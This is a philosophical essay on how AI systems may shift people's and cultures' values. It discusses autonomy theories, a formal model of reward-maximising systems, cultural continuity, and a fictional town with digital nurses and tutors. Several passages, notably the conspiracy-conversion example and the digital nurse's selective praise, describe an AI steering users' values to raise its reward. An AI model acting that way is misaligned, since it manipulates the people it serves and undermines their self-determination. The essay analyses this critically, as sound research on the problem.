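John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. The person must either not have resisted its development while paying attention to it, or be someone who would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits reflection, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose a man dislikes an ethnic minority because of a year of advertisements disguised as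 news. If he would have resisted had he seen this happening, the dislike isn't fully his own.

The test is less useful for people whose upbringing shaped the judgement they would use to examine it. A woman who learned as a child to obey may look back calmly and find nothing to resist. Christman can reply that such an upbringing inhibits reflection, but someone must then decide which upbringings do, which is most of what the test was meant to determine. A good change can also fail the test, as when an alcoholic fights every stage of the treatment that saves him.

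Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known argument that it matters how a person came to have her values. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth, her equally gifted colleague, has thought hard about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more publications from Beth, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any competing ones. Beth wakes up as devoted to work as Ann is. A test based only on their present states of mind must give the same result for both, although most people think something has gone badly wrong with Beth. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't practically get rid of.

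Harry Frankfurt would disagree. He held that if people identify with the motives they act on, it doesn't matter how they came to have them. In favor of his view, nobody chooses their early influences, and Ann's devotion also came from somewhere. But his view implies that Beth has no complaint, which is hard to accept.

Mele's account has a different problem, because some changes that bypass reasoning are welcome. A drug that lifts severe depression can change what someone cares about without any argument. One could plausibly reply that the patient's capacities were involved because she chose the drug, but this reply relies more on her control over the process than on whether the drug worked through reasons.

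### Whether the new values are better

One could ignore the history and ask only whether the new values are better. Someone who stops enjoying cruelty has improved, and it seems odd to need to know how the change happened before saying so. If some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, the standard stays fixed while the person changes, and the only difficulty is knowing what those truths are. Ammann thinks the question may be confused, since the change alters the framework for answering it. That seems too strong for cruelty, but it is more persuasive for changes about which well-informed people disagree, such as coming to value privacy less and companionship more.

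The test also misses some wrongs. If the dean had made Beth kinder instead of more productive, her values might have improved, but he would still have treated her mind as his to edit. In practice, whoever applies the test also has to rely on their own values, so a company that applies it to the users of its companion systems judges by its own values what counts as an improvement.

### Ammann's process test

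Ammann doesn't have to decide this, because her idea of legitimacy concerns only the process. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes how institutions gain and use power. Her main examples are three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel secretly falls asleep at a concert with a friend who loves jazz. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to instil it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, reads books about it and often goes to concerts.

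All three end up with much the same value, so any difference must come from the process. Ammann judges the process by self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change, and by the power to correct course, meaning how far they could slow, stop or redirect it while it was happening. Daniel does well on both, since he began freely and could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meeting with the cult, but its methods then exploited her psychology and undermined her ability to choose.

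Daniel can't listen out of love for jazz when he doesn't yet love it, so his reason for listening needs explaining. Ammann uses Agnes Callard's idea of a proleptic reason, a reason based on a value that someone can grasp only partly and indirectly. Daniel's suspicion that he is missing something is a reason of this kind. Callard takes such cases to show that acquiring a value can be rational, and that people can work towards caring about something. Paul's vampires fit this pattern less well, because the change comes all at once and leaves no time to revise a first inkling.

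Ammann concludes that Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley had no inkling to follow, the company chose the videos mainly for commercial reasons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have stopped watching. Ammann also concludes that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, describes her account as a starting point, and wants to test it against parenting and education. Those are hard cases for her criteria because small children direct very little of what they come to value. Most people's deepest values would therefore be illegitimate if self-determination were strictly necessary.

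Ammann also accepts that her test will sometimes reject good outcomes. A button that made everyone in the world peaceful would fail it, unless people had some way to opt out. Parenthood raises a similar problem, since a parent can decide freely to have a child but can't stop halfway. The power to correct course probably has to include the chance to refuse before an irreversible step, or the test would reject a change as ordinary as becoming a parent.

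With AI systems, the hardest question may be what counts as being able to stop. Some of the Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues brought the system one personal decision after another, and each of them could have closed the window at any time, as Finley can. But if a system weakens the wish to stop, being able to stop gives little protection, so Ammann's criteria require evidence about whether people actually stop, as well as whether they can.

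### A model in which the system changes the scores

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of the same problem. In a standard model of an AI system that learns from rewards, the world has a set of states, the system has a set of actions, and a rule gives the probability that each action leads to each new state. A reward function scores every step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Because the reward function is fixed, there is no question of whose scores to use.

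Carroll and colleagues' model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, includes a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state covers everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including beliefs and moods as well as values. Each θ has its own reward function. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the system can affect how the person will score its later actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the scores of every θ that the person could reach.

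In their main example, a system can either show a man conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, he scores each step at −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and at 10 if it does nothing. As a believer, he scores those steps at 100 and −100.

Suppose he starts in his natural state and the system acts five times. If it does nothing, his scores total 50. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he scores the first step at −100, because he isn't yet a believer, and the other four at 100 each, for a total of 300. A system that maximises the total of the scores he gives at each moment will therefore convert him. With only two steps, doing nothing would total 20 and conversion 0, but conversion has the higher total in any longer run. His natural self would score the five steps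 of conspiracy theories at −500, while the believer he becomes would score them at 500.

The choice of whose scores to use is what Carroll and colleagues call a notion of alignment. They compare eight.

| Notion | How it scores a policy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's view at each moment | The system converts the man, because his later scores repay the early loss |
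| Final reward | By the person's view at the end | The system converts him even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | By the person's view at the start | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | By the views he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on that path, and may still exploit a wish that he will regret |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his view at each moment, provided that the system leaves the path of his views unchanged | The system can often do nothing useful |
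| Myopic reward | By his present view of the next step only | The system still offers clickbait, whose costs come later |
| Privileged reward | By one view that the designer treats as correct | Somebody has to choose the view |
| ParetoUD | By every view he could reach, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | In many cases, only inaction qualifies |

Several of these resemble the philosophers' tests. Initial reward relies on the earlier self, final reward on the later self, and privileged reward can stand for Railton's informed self. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit to show that a system that follows a person's initial views can still have reason to change them. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that maximises his initial scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Natural shifts reward has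 the same result, since he would have kept the ambition without the system. Initial reward can also prevent someone from ever changing their mind. Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* warns about blocking legitimate change in this way.

Real-time reward can even produce a change that every version of the person opposes. In one example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and at 25 and 20 in the other. Both versions prefer inaction. But over five steps inaction totals 25, while influencing the person four times and then stopping totals 85, because the person scores both options higher in the second state. The sum is meaningful only if 20 points from one self are worth the same as 20 from another, which philosophers dispute.

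Carroll and colleagues also compare the conspiracy example with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired but wants once she has energy. They give her case the same scores and transitions as the conspiracy case, so no rule that uses only those can distinguish the two, even though many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Under ParetoUD, the AI influences neither person, which seems right for the man but may be wrong for Diana.

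ParetoUD does permit influence when all of a person's possible selves prefer it to inaction. For example, if Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck would be worst, a system may encourage either career. Such agreement is probably rare for changes in deep values.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the model. They assume that the system knows all the person's possible reward functions and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. The reward functions also score the system's actions but can't directly score the change from one set of values to another. They suggest adding this, which would bring the model closer to Ammann's test, since Daniel might welcome coming to love jazz through practice but reject acquiring the same love from a cult.

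These problems may already affect real systems. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement roughly follow real-time reward. They liken the usual method of training language models on human ratings to optimising final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to flatter or mislead them. They acknowledge that both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

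### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend inaction in practice. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit the influence. They propose that a system pursue the person's well-being under five constraints. It should not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values. The person should endorse the result at the end. The system should limit how much it changes their preferences, and it should not increase their factual errors. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

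The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as asking the later self, since Beth would endorse her new values, so the limit on influence would have to catch her case. Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under some baseline. They cap this distance at each step and also cap its sum over all steps. They describe the first cap as a limit on speed, but it limits only how far apart the two sets of preferences are at any moment, so a sudden jump would pass if it stayed under the cap. A shift that lasts a hundred steps adds ten times as much to the sum as an equal shift that lasts ten, so a lesson that someone remembers for life counts as far more influence than one they forget.

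The baseline is the most useful addition. Kanwal and Tran say it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. This avoids treating everything a good teacher does as suspect. But whoever chooses the baseline decides how much change is normal, and Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence. They don't claim their five constraints are the only correct ones, and they say that deciding which changes are improvements requires further value judgements.

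### One daughter in the town

Suppose a woman called Marta lives in the town that stopped nursing its dying. When her mother falls ill, Marta believes she must nurse her herself. After three exhausting weeks, she asks a digital mind, which she can dismiss at any time, to take the night shifts. It nurses well, and her mother is in less pain. Whenever Marta goes home to sleep, it warmly tells her she has done the right thing, but whenever she stays, it makes no comment. By the time her mother dies eight months later, Marta visits for an hour a day and thinks the old duty was cruel to everyone.

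In the first week, Marta would have been ashamed of visiting for only an hour a day, so her earlier self would think she has been corrupted. The later Marta has no regrets and would think she has grown. A better-informed Marta would know how much pain the nurse prevented, and would surely want the actual Marta to accept its help. It is less clear whether she would also want her to give up the duty, because being fully informed would include knowing what it is like to stay until the end, and that experience might strengthen the duty.

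The two historical accounts may also disagree. Under Christman's, much depends on how Marta would have reacted if she had noticed when the nurse praised her. Many people would have been angry, and if she would have been too, her new view isn't fully her own. Mele's account is easier for her to satisfy, because praise doesn't bypass someone's judgement the way brainwashing does, and she could probably still give up her new view. Asking whether her values are better leads back to the town's argument about whether less suffering outweighs what families learned from nursing.

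By Ammann's criteria, Marta's case resembles Finley's. She began freely and could have stopped, but she was trying to sleep and didn't realize she was moving towards a new view of her duty. The praise also affected her when she was tired and felt guilty. The change is partly legitimate, but less so the more of it the praise caused.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system that maximised Marta's final scores would have a reason to praise her away from the bedside, because the later Marta is easier to satisfy. ParetoUD gives a more sensible result. If both the earlier and later Marta want some nights off and less pain for their mother, it allows the night shifts but rules out the praise, which the earlier Marta would reject. This works only if the nursing and the praise can be separated, and a good nurse might change Marta's view of the duty without praising her. Kanwal and Tran's limit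 on influence depends on the baseline. The nurse changed Marta a great deal compared with eight months of nursing alone, but it may have changed her very little compared with a kind human night nurse who also told her to get some rest.

If the nurse had taught Marta its methods and invited her to argue with it about the duty, and she had still reached the same view, Christman's and Ammann's tests would favour the change much more clearly. The verdicts of the first and last Marta would stay the same.

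Marta's son was four when his grandmother died. He grew up thinking that digital minds nurse the dying, and he has never thought that he owed his mother anything different. Nobody manipulated him, and he has no earlier view to compare with his present one. A test of how one person's values changed can't apply to him, or to the other adults in the town who grew up as he did.

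## What makes a people the same people while its values change

Marta's son belongs to the same town as his great-grandparents, who would have been ashamed to let anyone else nurse their dying. To say that the town changed its values, rather than that a different town replaced it in the same place, we have to identify something that lasted other than its members, who die, and its values, which changed.

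This rules out the most natural idea of a culture, as the set of beliefs and values its members share. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, explains that people in any sizeable group disagree with one another and agree with many outsiders, and that if shared values defined the culture, it would end whenever its members revised them. Requiring people to hold only some items on a long list doesn't help much, since a strict cut-off excludes the group's own dissenters and a loose one includes outsiders. Philosophers call this mistake essentialism, the assumption that a culture has some core feature shared by all its members and nobody else. Patten was answering critics, including Jeremy Waldron and Samuel Scheffler, who doubt that any better idea of a distinct culture could justify protecting one.

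### Quebec's Quiet Revolution

In his 1989 book *Liberalism, Community, and Culture*, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished the character of a culture, meaning its norms, values and institutions at a given moment, from the cultural community or "structure", which continues to exist while its members change that character. His example was the Quiet Revolution in Quebec in the 1960s, when French-speaking Quebecers rapidly changed their schools, politics and religious life. Catholicism had been central to French Canadian identity, and a secular nationalism largely replaced it. Quebec's values changed greatly between 1955 and 1975, but it remained the same community.

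Kymlicka needed the distinction because he thought a culture gives people options and helps them judge which are worth pursuing, and that people must be free to change their minds. Protecting a culture's current values from its own members' second thoughts would defeat that purpose. Spinner-Halev (2016), in *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, describes the aim as protecting a community's ability to control itself, which allows change from inside while guarding against outsiders who might destroy the structure.

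But Kymlicka said little about what the structure is, and conceded that defining cultural communities is a "vexed problem". Callan, in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, objects that if the survival of the same population were enough, China's culture would have survived the Cultural Revolution as safely as Quebec's survived the Quiet Revolution. Quebec changed through institutions flexible enough to keep the peace, while institutions throughout China broke down. Callan concludes that much of a culture's content has to last as well. His contrast shows that a people needs working institutions to choose its values. It is less convincing as a test of whether a people remains the same, since hardly anyone thinks a different people emerged from the Cultural Revolution.

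### Who brings up the next generation

Kymlicka also suggested that a culture may properly change through its members' choices, but that something has gone wrong when outsiders' choices threaten its survival. Patten thinks this distinction can't serve as a test of whether a culture continues, because a culture can also disappear through its own members' choices. His example is John Terborgh's story about Misael, a Machiguenga man in the Peruvian Amazon with a legendary skill with the bow. Misael moved his family to the river town of Boca Manu because it has a better school. His skill is worth little there, and he does menial work. His children will grow up speaking Spanish among people who are mostly not Machiguenga. If enough families make the same choice, the culture will disappear.

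Terborgh thought the Machiguenga children were losing their culture because they would not have their father's skills or think as he did. Critics replied that their culture had always been changing, through dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and rubber companies. Patten agrees with Terborgh that a culture is being lost, but he thinks what matters is the break in how one generation forms the next.

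His argument starts with socialization, by which he means everything that shapes the beliefs and values of newcomers, including family, school, work, government, the media and language. Members of a culture control one of these institutions if they hold most of its key positions, or if most of the other people in it have already begun to absorb the culture elsewhere, as the children of Machiguenga parents have by the time they start school. Often both are true. A culture continues for as long as its existing members control the socialization of some group of newcomers, however much those newcomers later change. It is lost when its members no longer have that control, whether they gave it up or somebody took it.

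By this test, Quebec's culture continued. The generation that made the Quiet Revolution had been raised mainly by French-speaking Quebecers, and it raised the next generation of them. In Boca Manu, by contrast, outsiders teach Misael's children and later employ them.

Patten's social lineage account defines a culture as what people share when they have been shaped by the same formative conditions, distinct from those that shaped others. He compares this to how most biologists think of a species, as a population that breeds apart from other populations rather than as a list of traits. A species can therefore evolve without ceasing to exist. Members of a culture can also disagree about almost everything, just as siblings respond differently to the same parents.

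A culture can also continue an earlier one without being identical to it, and several cultures can continue the same one. By 1800 the cultures of France and French Canada both continued the French culture of 1600, but they were no longer the same culture, so they can't both have been identical to it.

The main advantage of Patten's account is that we can check whether a culture is continuing by looking at who runs its schools, newspapers and workplaces. But continuity carries little moral weight by itself, since a people that teaches its children to be cruel still counts as continuing. A school board made up entirely of rich men could also satisfy Patten's test, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture*, some scholars worry that those who run the formative institutions do not represent everyone else.

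A people also does not have to stay distinctive to remain the same people. Callan points out that Ireland has become far more like England since independence than it was under British rule, and that most Irish people are indifferent to this or approve of it, without caring any less about governing themselves. If a people keeps control of its institutions, it remains the same people even if its values come to resemble its neighbours'.

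### A generation that digital minds bring up

Suppose the digital minds in the town move from nursing into teaching and child care, until most children spend more of their waking hours with them than with human adults. Patten's test, which he wrote for human cultures, gives two answers here. Digital minds now hold the teaching posts, so the townspeople have lost control of the schools. But every pupil comes from a family in the town, and under the second half of his definition that might be enough for the town to keep control.

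Sharing a classroom with other children from the same culture shouldn't be enough to continue that culture. Some states took children from minority communities and put them in residential schools, where many of the pupils had already begun to absorb their parents' culture. Patten himself calls such policies a brutal effort to extinguish a culture. Who holds power in a school must therefore matter more than who sits in the classroom. Classmates do matter, because children learn a great deal from one another, and a child who spends the day with a private tutor has less chance to do so.

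It is harder to say who holds the power when the teachers are digital. It could be the digital mind, the parents and school board who can dismiss it, or the company that built it and can alter it. If the board sets the curriculum, sits in on lessons and can replace a tutor that teaches badly, the tutors are like foreign teachers on short contracts, and the town plausibly keeps control. If the board can only choose between two products from distant companies, it has little real control. Many towns may have only that choice if, as Caviola and Saad's respondents expected, most of the makers are in a few powerful countries.

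A million tutors built on one model could give children in distant countries much the same upbringing, even if each tutor adapted its jokes and pace to the child. Patten makes a similar point about families. Each brings up its children a little differently, but families often pass on the same wider influences, so millions of them may be carrying out one formative process. Patten describes cultural loss as the replacement of local processes by larger ones that a wider population shares. The tutored children would have a culture, but it would only partly continue their town's.

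How large a part would depend on what the townspeople still did themselves. Parents might still spend evenings with their children, speak the local dialect and hold the funerals. By this measure, the end of home nursing changed the town's culture but didn't destroy it, provided that townspeople were still bringing up the children. But children also used to learn from watching their parents sit up with a dying grandparent, so the town handed over a little of their upbringing along with the nursing. Losing one such practice probably doesn't break the continuity between generations, but losing thirty might, and the town may never notice which loss was decisive.

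A break in a culture need not be permanent. Patten notes that people have revived cultures by seeking out surviving members or, where none remained, by studying their language and texts. A digital mind that had kept the town's letters and recordings could help with such a revival, but it would also be choosing which of them to share.

### When a way of life stops making sense

Another possibility, besides change and broken transmission, is that a people survives, remembers everything and is free to teach it to its children, but finds that what it teaches no longer applies to anything. In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) takes this to be what happened to the Crow, a people of the western United States.

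The Crow lived by hunting buffalo and fought other tribes for hunting territory. According to *A Different Kind of Courage* (Taylor, 2007), a review of Lear's book, a Crow warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and was then bound to hold that line or die. Such an exploit was a coup, and the greatest honour went to those who had counted the most coups. Late in the nineteenth century, under pressure from the United States, the Crow gave up hunting and moved to a reservation. Decades later their chief, Plenty Coups, said that when the buffalo went away the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened".

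Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant if he was stating a truth and not just describing his grief. He answers that once war between the tribes had ended, nothing anyone did could be an act of counting coups. He contrasts someone who can't order a buffalo burger because the last buffalo is dead with someone in a world without restaurants, where nothing could be an act of ordering. People can still understand a brave act that a government has forbidden, and even attempt it, but a Crow man who planted his stick in a field on the reservation would not have been attempting to count coups.

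The damage spread because much of Crow life depended on war. Children were named after famous exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed mainly for success in war. A father who could not pass on a warrior's skills no longer knew quite what being a father involved. One Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

Patten's test doesn't detect this kind of loss. Even with complete control of their children's upbringing, the Crow could have taught them every word for bravery without giving them a way to be brave. But the Crow outlasted the concepts they lost. Plenty Coups described a dream that foretold the end of their way of life and advised them to listen like the chickadee, a bird the Crow associated with learning by watching others. He led them into farming, urged the young to attend universities, and took tribal lawyers to Washington,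 where they successfully lobbied to keep control of large territories. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, which is hope for a good that one doesn't yet have the concepts to understand.

About a century later, the Field Museum in Chicago put on an exhibition by Nina Sanders, its first Crow curator. In the University of Notre Dame's interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear describes the ceremony at which a tribal leader told Sanders, "You have counted coups today." Lear thinks Plenty Coups could not have imagined this use of the phrase. The Crow extended the concept themselves, out of their own tradition. That seems a better reason for calling it theirs than any likeness between the two kinds of coup, though one could object that this is a new idea with an old name, since a museum is not much like a battlefield.

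All this rests on one reading of a few words, and Lear says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups really meant. Sherman (2009), in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, asks what the "annihilation" of a culture means in this case, which is a fair question about a people who still hold ceremonies. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull, a contemporary, disagreed with Plenty Coups and thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to choose between the two men, while Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly.

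Taylor thinks people in modern societies are less exposed to this kind of collapse because the parts of their lives are more separate. A violinist who could never again play in a concert would suffer badly, but could still be a husband, earn money or be active in a church. Lee Sedol lost part of the point of playing Go but kept the rest of his life. Digital minds might weaken this protection by entering many parts of life at once, making people less necessary as earners, teachers, nurses and advisers within the same few years, though there is no evidence yet that this will happen.

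The town's old duty has not lost its meaning the way counting coups did. A daughter can still sit with her dying mother, who may want her there more than she wants the nurse. But if the daughter insisted on doing the nurse's work herself, and did it worse, her neighbours might look at her much as they would have looked at the man with the coup stick.

### Whether digital minds could belong

Patten's account ties culture to upbringing, not ancestry. He points out that people from the most varied backgrounds join institutions that other people's ancestors founded, and that those institutions shape them profoundly. He writes of "newcomers" in general, and nothing in his definition requires a newcomer to be human, only that the people formed it. A digital mind that has spent thirty years in a town, picked up its quarrels and changed its habits because the neighbours complained therefore has a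 much better claim to belong than one that learned from text from all over the world and arrived last week.

Belonging also depends partly on how people see themselves. When Lear first spoke at the Crow tribal college, an elder interrupted to ask, "Who are your people?" Lear had never considered the question, and answered that he was Jewish. Patten separates this sense of identity from culture, since a culture can shape someone who feels no attachment to it. For digital minds, feeling attached would be especially weak evidence of belonging, because a manufacturer could make them loyal to whichever town bought them.

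Digital minds raise two further difficulties because they are manufactured. First, if one digital mind from the town is a member, Patten's definition seems to make a thousand copies of it members too, since they all had exactly the same formation until they were copied. A company could then fill every post in the school with "members" overnight. Kymlicka worried about a human version of this. As Spinner-Halev explains, if indigenous peoples could not decide who counted as a member, white newcomers could outnumber them in their own communities and vote to change the rules on land. Second, a company might be able to retrain a digital mind and replace its values directly, whereas a foreign employer can bribe a human teacher but can't do that to her. As long as the company can do this, the town has not fully taken over the mind's formation, and it seems reasonable not to count the mind as a full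 member.

Consciousness may also matter here. Patten argues that a culture matters to its members mainly because it gives them a range of options and because they are attached to it. Neither reason applies to a system that has no interests. Such a system could still carry the town's culture, as a songbook does, without being one of the culture's members.

Whether digital minds are members of a people decides whether their influence comes from outside. If the tutors in the town's school are outsiders, the town has handed its children's upbringing to others, and on Patten's test its culture is being lost even if every parent agreed. If the tutors are members, the town is bringing up its own next generation, and whatever the children come to value is an ordinary change, even though the lessons could be identical. The company that sells the tutors therefore has a motive to call them neighbours,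 and older residents who dislike what the young are learning have a motive to call them foreign. Membership may be better understood as a matter of degree, which Patten's definition allows, since people share a culture to the extent that they share formative conditions. A digital mind might get its views on nursing from thirty years of the town's arguments, and its reluctance to criticise its manufacturer from the manufacturer. Its influence would then be the town's own on nursing and foreign on the manufacturer.

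### One people or many

Humanity as a whole does not fit Patten's definition well, because its common institutions are limited and until now it has had no other group to be distinct from. Humanity is even further from what Kymlicka, in his later work, called a societal culture, whose institutions cover the whole range of life and usually belong to one territory and one language.

Digital minds would supply the missing contrast, because they need not share the experience every human has had of being a helpless infant in the care of other humans. Patten holds that conditions of life shape people as well as institutions do, so contact might give humanity a better claim to be one people than it has ever had. Whether that claim is strong enough depends on the purpose for which it is made, since he holds that what we should count as a culture depends partly on which questions we need to answer.

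Treating humanity as the only people that counts would be dangerous for small peoples. Other humans ended the Crow's way of life. If humanity were the only people, an American company whose systems brought up the children of a Peruvian village would not be an outsider. But if only the smaller peoples count, no people is in a position to decide how many digital minds the world should contain, although the decision would affect all of them. Patten avoids the choice by letting memberships nest, borrowing Scheffler's example of someone who is Western, American, Californian and northern Californian at once. In the same way, the company can be both an outsider to the village and a fellow member of humanity, and which of these matters depends on what is being decided.

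Digital minds might even inherit human culture. Humans build the first ones and train them largely on human writing, so existing members of the culture control how the newcomers are formed. By Patten's test, the newcomers' culture would therefore continue the human one, much as French Canada's culture continued that of France. The link would weaken once digital minds began to form one another. It would also be stronger for some peoples than for others. The Machiguenga have probably written very little of the training text, so a digital mind that learned from it would inherit almost nothing from their culture.

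## Judging change in a whole culture

The tests for one person don't work for Marta's son because he never held the old duty, and much of his town may never have held it either. Many grandparents probably died still believing in the duty, and many of their grandchildren grew up without it. The town's values could then have reversed even though comparing any one person's values before and after would not reveal it.

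### How much changes between generations

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) describes two rival theories of how public opinion changes. One, which goes back to Karl Mannheim and Norman Ryder, is close to Inglehart's view that a culture changes largely as the young replace the old. The other is that adults change their opinions when they learn something new.

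The theories predict different patterns when researchers ask the same people the same question three times. If changes of mind last, as the updating theory holds, a person's third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If people only stray now and then from a settled answer, as the settled theory holds, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared these patterns in 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, whose panels answered about every two years. Counting each panel separately, the settled theory fitted better in 71% of 536 sets of answers and the updating theory in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating theory fitted better in every panel for only three questions, all about habits or possessions: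 reading a newspaper, going to a bar and keeping a gun at home.

Each panel ran for only about four years, and the method can detect lasting change without measuring how many people changed. On some questions, including some about gay rights, adults did seem to change their minds for good. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that the evidence for stability comes from short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones, in which people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Caring for a dying parent could be one such transition. So generational replacement probably accounts for much of a culture's change, though not all of it. To that extent, nobody changes her mind, and nobody can approve the change having held both the old and the new values.

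Adding up individual choices can also mislead when adults do have a view, because their choices depend on one another. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60% of the women and 58% of the men thought female genital mutilation should end, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, attributes this contradiction to the marriage market. A family that stopped alone would make its daughter unmarriageable, so parents kept up a custom they would have given up if other families had too. Judging that culture by its members' individual decisions would have given a false picture of what most of them wanted.

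### A town with two kinds of people

A simple model shows how free choices can add up to a result that nobody chose. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Divide the town's adults into those who hold the duty to nurse their kin and those who don't. Each year a share x of the holders drop the duty, and a share y of the others take it up. If p is the share who hold it this year, next year's share is

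p(1 − x) + (1 − p)y.

If a fraction x of the people who hold the duty drop it each year, and a fraction y of everyone else take it up, the share p who hold it stops changing when as many people drop it as take it up. At that point xp = y(1 − p), so p = y/(x + y). Each year, the gap between the current share and this value is multiplied by 1 − x − y.

Suppose everyone in a town holds the duty at first, and each year 3% of those who hold it drop it while 1% of those who don't take it up. The share who hold it tends to 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. It starts 75 points above that level, and the gap shrinks by 4% a year, so after about 17 years the gap has halved and about 62% of the town still hold the duty. Believers lose their majority after 27 years. If the two rates were swapped, the share would settle at 75%. In both cases, the final share doesn't depend on the starting share.

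The long-run level depends only on the ratio of x to y, and the speed of approach depends on their sum. If both rates were ten times smaller, the first town would still approach 25%, but its distance from that level would take about 173 years to halve.

Every switch in this model may be free and well informed, but whoever can influence x and y determines what share of the town ends up believing, and small influences are enough. Changing what two in every hundred people on each side do each year would bring the town to 25% believers instead of 75%. An investigator who interviewed residents would find that 97 of every 100 believers had kept their belief that year and that the other three had reasons for giving it up.

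The same arithmetic describes a town where no adult changes her mind. Suppose 4% of adults die or leave each year, whatever their views, and are replaced by young people, a quarter of whom hold the duty. Next year's share is then 0.96p + 0.04 × 0.25, which equals the formula above with x at 3% and y at 1%. An investigator therefore can't tell from counts of believers whether adults changed their minds or were replaced by young people with different views.

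An individualist could reply that if each switch was free, 25% is what free people arrived at. The model doesn't refute this, since weather, wages and fashion also affect x and y without anyone being wronged. But it does show that whether each switch is free is a separate question from which way the whole culture moves, so someone who controls the culture's direction can truthfully say that each switch was free.

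### Why a changed culture's approval proves little

In the town that settles at 25%, three in four people think the old duty was wrong, while in the town that settles at 75%, three in four think it right. Each town endorses its own outcome by the same margin, so a vote could not show which had changed for the worse.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people judge their culture by preferences the culture has formed, which he calls the reflexivity problem. A gradual shift caused by AI systems therefore feels to them like wanting different things, and may never produce the sense of loss that would make them resist. By contrast, people notice unemployment, and they can see that they have lost political power when their votes stop mattering. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations are insufficient safeguards, because each relies on people recognising what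 has happened to them. He uses "memetic capture" for the extreme case, in which AI systems have displaced people from making, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, and people can no longer tell.

The problem is real, but it applies to every deep change of values, good or bad. If we discounted later approval for this reason, we would have to discount modern approval of the abolition of slavery as heavily as a captured people's contentment. The problem is also smaller when some of the relevant values survive the change, as they usually do, because people can use those to judge the rest. The townspeople still care about pain, for instance, so they can judge the new arrangement by whether the dying suffer less. They are much worse placed to judge what was lost with the old duty, such as familiarity with death, if they no longer value it. A people's later approval is therefore better evidence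 about some parts of a change than about others.

The problem becomes harder when the AI system that influences a people's values also takes its instructions from them. Suppose an adviser in the model town sides with the majority out of respect for local opinion. When more than half the town accept the duty, its advice keeps x at 1% and y at 3%. When fewer than half do, its advice keeps x at 3% and y at 1%. A town that starts with 51% in favour climbs towards 75%, and one that starts with 49% sinks towards 25%. A two-point difference, which a hard winter might cause, grows towards fifty points, even though the adviser serves the majority faithfully in both towns.

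An adviser that deferred to each person separately would instead tell believers they were right to believe and doubters they were right to doubt, so fewer people would change their minds in either direction. The town would stay close to wherever it stood when the adviser arrived, which is the blocking of legitimate change that Ammann warns about. The AI disobeys no one in either case. Newspapers and politicians also follow opinion while shaping it, but a town usually has several of them, and they disagree. If most households consult the same AI, there may be no such disagreement to counteract the feedback.

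### What a people would approve of

One way around the reflexivity problem is to ask what a changed people would approve of under better conditions, rather than what it actually approves of. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) makes a similar proposal for a superintelligent AI. Because the AI's makers might get a list of moral principles wrong, they would instead have it work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together".

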